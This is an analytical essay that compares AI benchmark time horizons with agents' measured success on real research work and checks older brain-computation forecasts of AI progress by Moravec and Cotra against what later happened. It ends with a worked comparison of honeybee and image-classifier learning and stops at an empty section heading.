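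Naam estimated the benchmark figures in this comparison from the ECI, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. In May 2026, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which is 21 times the Google figure and 12 times the OpenAI one. Those ratios are probably too low for October, because models had improved by then, but some of the factor of 33 to 41 comes from extrapolating.

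OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how an AI classifier looked at the tasks researchers had given coding agents, estimated how long a person would have needed, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own.

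The first two rows of the table below are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from fitting METR's S-shaped curve to those figures, using 170 and 339 minutes as the midpoints of the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

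The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because Naam's figure includes an upward adjustment and this one does not. But the fit suggests that the low number is not a mistake. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks that take a person about three hours, but fewer than 80% of those that take half an hour.

A single horizon also covers very different kinds of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests for code that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, an article on the Russian site iXBT, also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

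### How much of the gap is real?

Part of the gap may come from whose time each side measured. METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take newcomers to a project, and the contractors whom Kwa and colleagues timed took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimated the time of a researcher who knew the code, dividing by those ratios would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 2- and 7-fold, and Google's 41-fold gap to between 2- and 8-fold. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten and argues, correctly, that this can't explain the whole gap. But if the classifier estimated a newcomer's time, the correction wouldn't apply.

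Real requests can be ambiguous or impossible, while benchmark makers try to remove such tasks. If one request in ten were impossible for anyone, the October success rates on the others would be 51% and 39% instead of 46% and 35%, and the 80% horizon in the table would rise from 16 minutes to 26. If one in five were impossible, the horizon would be 44 minutes, still far short of nine hours. Naam adjusts for such requests and for errors in the agents' tools, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on how often researchers are assumed to make impossible requests. Naam mentions no such adjustment for Google, which may account for some of the difference between 9 minutes and 16.

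Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, which can bias the figures in either direction. If they delegate only what they expect an agent to manage, the success rate is too high. If they do the easy short tasks themselves and delegate the awkward ones, the success rate on short tasks is too low, and so is the 80% horizon. Their choices also change as models improve. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from researchers delegating different tasks. A shift to harder tasks could equally hide progress. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that users of its coding agent moved towards harder tasks as it got better, and that by May 2026 more than 70% had given it a task that would take a person over an hour.

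In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's headline 50% horizon does not address reliability, which is a good reason to look at a stricter standard. But the 80% horizon is very sensitive to how steeply success falls with task length. If OpenAI's agents had completed 37% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve through the two points would be flatter and the implied 80% horizon would *fall* from 16 minutes to about 10, while the 50% horizon would barely change. Naam had more than these two task lengths to draw on, so the published estimate should be less sensitive to such changes, but it is still affected by them.

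Naam also claims that the gap is widening, but whether it is depends on the success level. In the table, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is within the range of METR's benchmark trends, while the 80% horizon doubles about every 19 months. Over the same seven months, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI rose at 16.4 points a year, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. By the five-point rule, the 80% horizon should have grown 3.8-fold, but it grew about 1.3-fold.

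The gap is probably real but much smaller than 33 to 41 times when both sides of the comparison measure the same thing. The low numbers are still the relevant ones for a manager deciding what work to give an AI without checking the results.

### Tests that look more like jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. People judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

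That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is improving only at tasks a program can grade. In log odds, the gain was about 0.25 a month, compared with 0.29 a month on FrontierMath's Tier 4 between July 2025 and May 2026. The comparison is rough, and the result depends on one model. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%. Freelance projects also usually come with a brief, so the client has already decided what needs doing.

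In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two have about the same ECI score. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

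An employer's standard is a strict test, and a model could go from 40% to 82% of it without passing a single task. So "none of six" doesn't show how fast models are improving. The 17-point difference between two models with the same ECI is more informative, because it means the index doesn't capture something that matters at work.

Researchers from Princeton and elsewhere tested how well AI agents do open-ended research, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent. Each agent had six days and a $3,000 budget, and neither spent half the money. The papers' original authors reviewed the results, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both, as R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports. The agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments. But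 AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that they dropped their most ambitious aims on the first day and answered criticism by adding caveats.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the agents that wrote them mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the agents' own AI reviewers found many of the same faults, so bias can't fully explain the criticism.

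Reliability is a problem on simpler work too. ShellBench tests agents on personal errands in a simulated setting with emails, calendars, receipts and attempted fraud. Leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. GPT-6 Astra did best, yet it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Even an agent with a 79% chance of success on each run would succeed in three independent runs only 49% of the time. But someone who relies on an agent to remember a school pickup needs it to work every time, and the agents forgot the child in 79.5% of cases.

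### What customers pay, and how fast developers work

Customers paid far more for AI in 2025 than forecasters predicted. Participants in the AI 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (monthly revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. If benchmark scores greatly exaggerated the value of AI, we might expect customers to notice and pay less than predicted.

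Part of the error came from the survey form, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many participants assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. Measured in doublings from $6.4 billion, the pace multiplier was 1.7, well above the multipliers for most benchmarks in the same survey.

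Revenue is evidence that people find AI useful, but not that it can do their jobs. A company may pay a lot for an assistant that saves each employee ten minutes at a time. Unlike the revenue forecast, other real-world forecasts in the survey were too high. For example, participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

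Studies of developers' speed come closer to measuring ability at work, and the best-known result was a slowdown. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial from early 2025 in which METR let 16 experienced open-source developers use AI on some of their tasks but not others. They took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. This gap between belief and result is a strong reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. The slowdown itself is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and AI had less to contribute in this trial because the developers knew their projects unusually well.

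Repeating the trial has become difficult. In a February update, METR (2026) described developers choosing which tasks to enter in its new study. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers hold back the tasks on which they most want AI, the trial will miss AI's largest benefits and underestimate the speed-up. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay.

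The companies' own evidence is mixed. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers suggest that staff expected substantial benefits from the agents, but the choices were hypothetical. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini was starting to help build its successor. But *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

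That finding rests on a survey of 12 senior staff, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The same article reports that AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but people had fully delegated only 11.9% of code changes in September, up from 7.5% in April. It also reports that an internal index of Gemini's performance on 92 tests had risen 30% faster since April than before, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. These results and METR's finding of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic may both be right, since they concern different companies.

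### A widening gap or a delay?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. The shadow evaluations and the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon support their view. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who argued that METR's horizons and the ECI point to very short timelines.

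The other view is that real work follows the benchmarks after a delay. A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, so if AI's horizon on real work doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark estimate in 20 months. Naam concedes that exponential growth would quickly close even a hundredfold gap, but doubts that real-world ability is growing that fast. Zvi reads METR's findings at Anthropic as a sign that full automation of AI research may be less than a year away. The rise of the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% fits the delay view better.

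The two views imply different delays. On METR's tasks, the best 80% horizon passed 16 minutes at some point between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November. OpenAI's agents were at about that level on real work in October 2026, a delay of 11 to 20 months. METR's figure of 3.1 hours dates from May 2026, so if the delay stays the same, OpenAI's agents should reach three hours on real work, at 80% success, between April 2027 and January 2028. If their horizon on real work instead keeps doubling every 19 months, it will still be under half an hour in January 2028.

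A fair test would need a fixed set of tasks, because researchers will keep changing what they delegate. OpenAI could save a sample of its October 2026 requests, including the vague ones, and give them to each new model. People who don't know which model did the work would then grade the results. An 80% horizon of three hours on that sample would be strong evidence for a delay, while a half-hour horizon would favour the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan.

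## Checking forecasts based on the computing power of brains

Some forecasters estimate how much computation a brain performs and ask when developers will be able to afford as much, rather than starting from what AI systems can already do, as benchmark scores and growth rates do. They assume that a machine with about as much computation as a brain should, given suitable training, manage tasks about as hard as those the brain can do. Some have defended this assumption by comparing AI systems with animals of similar computing power, such as honeybees.

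For the premise to hold, the machine's algorithms must also use computation about as efficiently as the brain does, and developers must have enough data of the right kind and be able to afford the training. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

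### Moravec's schedule

Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox, started from the retina, because scientists understood it well and robot vision programs already did a similar job. The calculation in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) runs as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
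3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The third step is the least reliable. Moravec scaled from the retina to the brain by size, but by his own figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion compared with 100 million). Scaling by neurons would give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate.

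Moravec checked the larger figure against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue's computing power was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so a very different figure would also have passed the check.

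Moravec then matched computers to animals. By his conversion, a 100-MIPS robot of the 1990s had about the mental power of a housefly. In *Rise of the Robots* he predicted robots with "cognitive abilities similar in many respects to those of a lizard" by 2010 and "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being" by 2040. In his book *Robot* he predicted mouse-like machines in about 2020 and monkey-like ones in about 2030.

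Moravec's 1998 forecast looks very good on hardware. He wrote that the 100 million MIPS would "arrive in home computers before 2030", and he had a price of about $1,000 in mind. If we count an instruction as one arithmetic operation, Carlsmith's figures imply that a chip that fast cost about $10,000 in 2020. If that price halves every two and a half years, it will fall tenfold in a little over eight years, reaching about $1,000 in late 2028.

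Moravec predicted that the lizard-like robots of 2010 would be as big as people and would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. His forecast about chores was wrong. Nobody sold such a robot in 2010, and Levermore found in 2023 that robotics was still behind the schedule experts had predicted. We can't tell whether robots matched a lizard's abilities, or check his forecast for mouse-like robots, because he didn't specify a test of what either animal can do. It also isn't clear that animals' abilities can be ranked on a single scale.

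The forecast date for human-level AI can't be checked yet, but Moravec had given an earlier date in 1988, predicting human-level AI by 2010, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*. Computers reached the processing power Moravec had projected for 2010 two years early, but human-level AI did not follow.

In 1998 Moravec also predicted the order in which computers would match human abilities, basing it on his paradox rather than on counts of operations. He expected arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and finally locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. He was right that theorem proving would come before household robots. But language models could hold a fluent conversation years before they could prove hard theorems, so at least written social interaction came earlier than he expected.

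### The brain in operations per second

Joseph Carlsmith made a more careful estimate for Open Philanthropy in 2020, after consulting more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. In the simplest version, the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal counts as about one FLOP (a single arithmetic operation). That makes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

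Carlsmith found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. He also considered the upper bound set by physical limits on computing with the brain's energy supply. Finally, he considered Moravec's approach of scaling up from a part that machines can imitate. He trusted estimates based on the retina less, because it differs from the rest of the brain and because newer models of its cells imply higher numbers. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ still falls within Carlsmith's range.

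These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough with the right software, which might be very hard to create. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's range, but nobody knew how to make it think like a person. By then, computing speed was no longer the obstacle, at least for a rich government.

### Cotra's biological anchors

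Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built the cost of training into the forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and raised it to 10¹⁶, on the assumption that AI would use computation less efficiently than the brain. She then estimated the training requirement in six ways, which Alexander's essay gives in round numbers:

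| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| All the computation in animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

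The weights leave 10% unassigned. The first row is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s multiplied by the roughly 10⁹ seconds of childhood and adolescence. For the last row, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal, which treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm. Feedback times matter because a system that has to wait years to learn whether it did well needs far more computation for each piece of feedback.

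Only these requirements are based on comparisons with biology, and the estimates for the three brain-sized networks also rely on experiments about how much training a network of a given size needs. The rest of the forecast consists of economic and technical trends. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and algorithmic progress to halve the computation needed for a given ability every two to three years.

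Together these gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She was also very uncertain about the method. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the chance by 2036 as 2% in her conservative version and 45% in her aggressive one.

### Which inputs were right

The median forecast of 2052 is still 26 years away, so nobody can score it yet. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander calls it twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, mostly for the late 2020s to the 2040s, which could also be wrong. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022.

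Several of the inputs can now be checked against what happened. The lowest anchor, 10²⁴ FLOP, was clearly too low. GPT-4 took about thirty times as much computation to train, and it did not change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

For the trends, Alexander draws on *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson extended Cotra's approach to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander wrote in February that this speedup had barely begun. METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests that it has since become substantial.

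Cotra forecast spending well. She predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, which is 2.5 times the $400 million that Epoch AI estimates it cost to train GPT-4.5. That error is small compared with the growth in spending, which was several hundredfold. According to Alexander, the most expensive run before her report had cost a little over $1 million.

Alexander judges that Cotra and Davidson both came close on spending and the price of computation, but ignored the trend towards longer training runs. That seems generous to Davidson, because the settings Crox lists imply that the physical computation in the largest training runs would grow about 1.9-fold a year, while Epoch AI measured four- to fivefold growth.

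Cotra's big error was in algorithmic progress. Halving the requirement every two to three years makes each FLOP about 1.3 times as useful every year, but Epoch AI's figure is about 3. Over six years the difference compounds to

(3 ÷ 1.3)⁶ ≈ 150.

By 2026, then, better algorithms had made each FLOP about 150 times more valuable than Cotra's rate implied.

### Why an old, easy task misled the estimate

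Cotra took her rate mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark classifier from 2012. The best model of 2019 needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of 1.7 a year.

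Cotra slowed this down to two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can directly optimise a narrow, well-defined test, whereas nobody could measure improvements on transformative AI before it existed. The argument was sensible, and she warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on the other main ones, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. The 150-fold error is the product of about 5-fold from her adjustment, (1.7 ÷ 1.3)⁶, and about 30-fold from the figure she started with, (3 ÷ 1.7)⁶.

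That figure was low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the big efficiency gains on it. Alexander reports that in later research, the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

Chess shows how this happens. Paul Christiano, whose comments Alexander's essay reprints, compared a program that won the computer chess championship in 1995 with a modern one. Modern software would have needed about 50 times less computing power to win that championship, so software seems to have improved 50-fold. The improvement is far larger when measured by the computing power needed to match the best programs of 2015, because the old software could hardly reach that level on any computer. Old methods often work nearly as well as new ones when computing power is limited, but stop improving as it grows. Comparing them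 only at the level the old methods reached therefore misses most of what the new methods add.

The figure of 3 also depends on which models one compares. It comes from an analysis of models from 2012 to 2023 that looked only at pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages, and puts the yearly gain at 16 to 60 times. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that this result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency. If the objection is right, the higher range describes how quickly others catch up with an inefficient leader. The figure of 3 would then remain the better guess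 for progress among efficient models, and Cotra's 1.3 was too low in either case.

### Objections to using the brain at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in December 2021 that basing AI forecasts on the brain's computing power was a mistake. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that we overlook this because we understand neither the brain's methods nor those of a future AI.

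Karnofsky answers in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the comparison with brains gives a latest date for transformative AI, not an exact one. AI should match the brain once it has as much computation to work with, or sooner if evolution did not find the best possible algorithms. This argument holds only if researchers find good algorithms soon after they have enough computing power to run them. A latest date of 2052 is also compatible with transformative AI in 2030, so it is little help in deciding how urgently to prepare. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that most of the criticism concerns assumptions the biological anchors report explicitly does not make.

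*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) criticises the averaging of the anchors. Averaging several noisy measurements of one quantity makes sense, but an average of guesses is no better than the process that produced them. The essay takes the nematodes as a sign that this process was not grounded in reality, since their computation makes up over 90% of the evolution anchor. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network with feedback in hours barely changes the result. He is right about the median, but this also means that most of the anchors had little effect on it, and that the central date depended mainly on one guess about how long feedback takes.

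Another weakness emerged only in 2026, in how Cotra tried to estimate how far human designs fall short of natural ones. She compared, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. *Open Thread 422* reports David Schneider-Joseph's point that these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. They therefore can't be used to determine how good AI algorithms were in 2020, the year from which Cotra started counting algorithmic progress. At the rate of progress she assumed, moving the start back to 2000 would cut the requirement for 2020 about 250-fold.

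Yudkowsky also expected new methods to speed up AI progress, and reasoning models are a plausible example. According to the critical essay, GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from longer reasoning. One commenter defended Cotra by arguing that longer reasoning gave perhaps two years of progress almost for free, but that extending it soon costs more than hiring people. That fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models brought a one-off jump, but not its finding that they then improved faster than ordinary models had.

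So far the evidence favours Yudkowsky on direction, but we can't say much about his accuracy because he offered few numbers. The main one was an even-odds bet on 2030, which Alexander described as not totally serious.

### How a good estimate produces a date decades out

Suppose training transformative AI takes *R* FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, and the largest training run that year used *C*. If effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

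log(*R* ÷ *C*) ÷ log *g*.

Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra's rates from 2025 onwards multiply to give growth of about 2.5-fold a year, the same as in Davidson's model. Crox estimates the actual growth at about 12-fold a year. The middle column below corrects only the rate of algorithmic progress, which raises the growth from 2.5-fold to 5.8-fold a year.

| Training needed (FLOP) | 2.5 times a year | 5.8 times a year | 12 times a year |
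|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2038 | 2029 | 2026 |
| 10³³ | 2045 | 2033 | 2029 |
| 10³⁶ | 2053 | 2037 | 2032 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2065 | 2044 | 2037 |

This calculation leaves out the limits on spending in Cotra's model, but it shows that Cotra's date depended more on the trends than on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. With a requirement of 10³³ FLOP, correcting the growth rate moves the date by 16 years, and correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves it by 12. If the training requirement rises in proportion to the brain's speed, going from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other, a factor of 10,000, moves the date by about ten years at the slow growth rate and less than four at the fast one.

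In 2022 Alexander tested the model by changing several inputs at once. The result looked robust because the changes partly offset each other, so the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He made algorithms improve faster, which made the forecast earlier. But he also made computing prices fall more slowly and cut the share of national income that anyone would spend on training from 1% to 0.1%, which made it later. Even his faster rate for algorithms, which halved the computing needed every 18 months, was an improvement of only about 1.6 times a year, far below 3 times a year.

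Better inputs don't guarantee a good date either. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also had to judge how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could automate. He chose 2.5% of tasks and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in evidence. In his aggressive scenario, he chose 10% and assumed that growth would not slow. That scenario had AI close to saturating FrontierMath's first three tiers around the end of 2025, but the best score then was 40.7%. It also had AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which is less than a month away, so it has almost certainly failed.

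The growth rate can also fall. Crox expects the present growth in physical computation to become unaffordable around 2030. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on the computation available for experiments. If that is right, a slowdown in spending would slow algorithmic progress too. Forecasts that assume twelvefold growth could then be too early because their assumed growth rate is wrong, which is also why Cotra's forecast now looks too late.

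## A worked comparison of honeybees and image classifiers

Nobody can yet check whether a machine with as much computing power as a human brain would match a person. The idea is easier to test with insects, because ordinary AI systems already use as much computation as an insect's brain. If a brain's computing power predicts what it can do, an image classifier that uses about as much computation as a bee should perform about as well as a bee. Cotra relied on this comparison in her 2020 report, claiming that computer vision systems were about as good as honeybees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked that claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021).

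### Why few-shot classification

Few-shot classification means recognising new categories from very few examples. In a five-way one-shot task, a system gets one labelled picture from each of five unfamiliar categories and must decide which of the five another picture belongs to, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

Shor wanted a task relevant to AI that could transform the world, and reasoned that a system good at learning from few examples could teach itself much else. Arithmetic would have been a poor choice because brains did not evolve to do it. A human brain performs perhaps a couple of quadrillion operations while adding two six-digit numbers, which a computer does in one. A task that bees did evolve for could instead favor the bees, because they may inherit much of the solution. Sorting photographs seemed to fall between the two.

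Shor admits that this case is not very strong, and that the main reason for choosing the task was that biologists and AI researchers had both already studied it. Bees can also pick out symmetrical shapes about 85% of the time, tell human faces apart, and distinguish paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso. Shor thought that the symmetry task was too easy, that the face task was not few-shot learning, and that the paintings were less like the pictures researchers use to test AI.

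### The bees in the maze

The bees' score comes from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. They trained honeybees to fly through a maze with three chambers. In the first chamber, a bee saw a sample picture. It then flew into the second and saw, through a transparent wall, four more pictures at the far end of the third. Each had a tube in the middle, but only the tube in the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube a bee landed on as its choice.

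The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. During training, the correct picture was an exact copy of the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose it 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and they matched pictures they had never seen just as well. Then the researchers made the correct answer a different picture from the same category, such as another landscape. The bees still chose correctly about 60% of the time, although nobody had trained them to sort pictures by category.

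The researchers kept moving the correct picture so that the bees could not learn its position. When all the pictures were the same, the bees chose at random, which rules out finding the sugar by smell. But the researchers left the sugar in place during the tests to keep the bees coming back, so the bees may have learned a little from the tests themselves. To limit this, the researchers tested each bee for only about two visits at a time, with ordinary training in between.

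Oddly, the bees did no better at finding an exact copy than at finding another member of the category, so most of their mistakes probably had little to do with categories. Shor blames their eyesight. A bee's eye resolves about 100 by 100 points, and from the second chamber each picture would have covered only about 20 by 20 points.

### Matching the scores

For the classifier, Shor chose a test with similarly small pictures, CIFAR-FS, which has 100 categories of photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier, from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019), turns each picture into a list of numbers, then uses the labelled examples to draw boundaries between the categories. It scored 72.8% on five-way one-shot tasks with categories that were not in its training data.

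The bees had only four pictures to choose from, which made guessing easier. Shor modelled the choice as a set of yes-or-no detectors, one per category, all with the same error rate, and concluded that 60% on four-way tasks corresponds to about 55% on five-way tasks. A cruder method gives a similar figure. If a bee recognises the right picture with probability *p* and otherwise guesses, then *p* + (1 − *p*)/4 = 0.60, so *p* is 0.467. With five pictures, the bee would score 0.467 + 0.533/5, or 57%.

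The classifier therefore did clearly better than the bees, even though Shor had picked the lowest score on a public list of results. One reader wondered whether such tiny pictures contain enough information for a much higher score. Pictures of 32 by 32 pixels do, since *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) reports a score of almost 78% at that size.

### The arithmetic

Shor estimated the classifier's computation by scaling down from a similar network called ResNet-18:

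1. ResNet-18 needs about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels.
2. The classifier has 12 layers instead of 18, so multiply by 12/18.
3. Its pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, so multiply by (32/112)², or 0.082.
4. The result is about 2.7 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture. Shor's figure is 2 × 10⁷, partly because the post has 122 where it should have 112.

For the bee, Shor used Carlsmith's method and assumed that a bee's neurons work like human ones:

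1. A billion synapses × 0.3 signals a second × 10 FLOP per signal = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
2. A million neurons × 10⁴ FLOP/s each, for deciding when to fire = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
3. The total is 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The mushroom bodies, which handle learning and much of vision, contain about a third of the neurons, so the task gets about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
4. Five seconds per choice gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

On these figures, the bee used about 1,000 times as much computation as the classifier and scored lower. Five seconds per choice is a guess. About ten bees made two visits each in a ten-minute test, so a visit took at most 30 seconds, and choosing a picture took only part of that.

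### A mistake that nearly cancels out

Shor suggested that calculating the classifier's computation from its design would be more accurate than scaling from another network. *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues, 2024) lists 525 million multiply-and-add steps per picture of this size for the same type of network. Adding up the layers that Lee and colleagues describe gives 523 million. Each step is two operations, so classifying a picture takes about 10⁹ FLOP, some 40 times the scaled estimate.

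The scaling went wrong mainly because the two networks shrink pictures at different stages. ResNet-18 starts by cutting the number of points in a picture about 16-fold, so nearly all its layers have much less to process. Lee and colleagues' classifier runs its first layers on the full picture and shrinks it step by step after that. It is also slightly larger, with 12.4 million adjustable numbers to ResNet-18's 11.2 million, according to *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2022). Under the corrected estimate, the bee used only about 20 times as much computation as the classifier.

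But that classifier scored 72.8%, and the bees' converted score is 55%. In the same table, Lee and colleagues list a much simpler four-layer network that scored 55.5%. By the same count, it needs about 2.8 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, so the bee used about 770 times as much. Shor's factor of 1,000 is therefore roughly right, but for a different network from the one Shor chose. Such networks can also run on very modest hardware. *PEFSL* (Grativol, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 54% on a different set of pictures, also at 32 by 32 pixels, using a battery-powered device that took 30 milliseconds per picture.

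### Changing one assumption at a time

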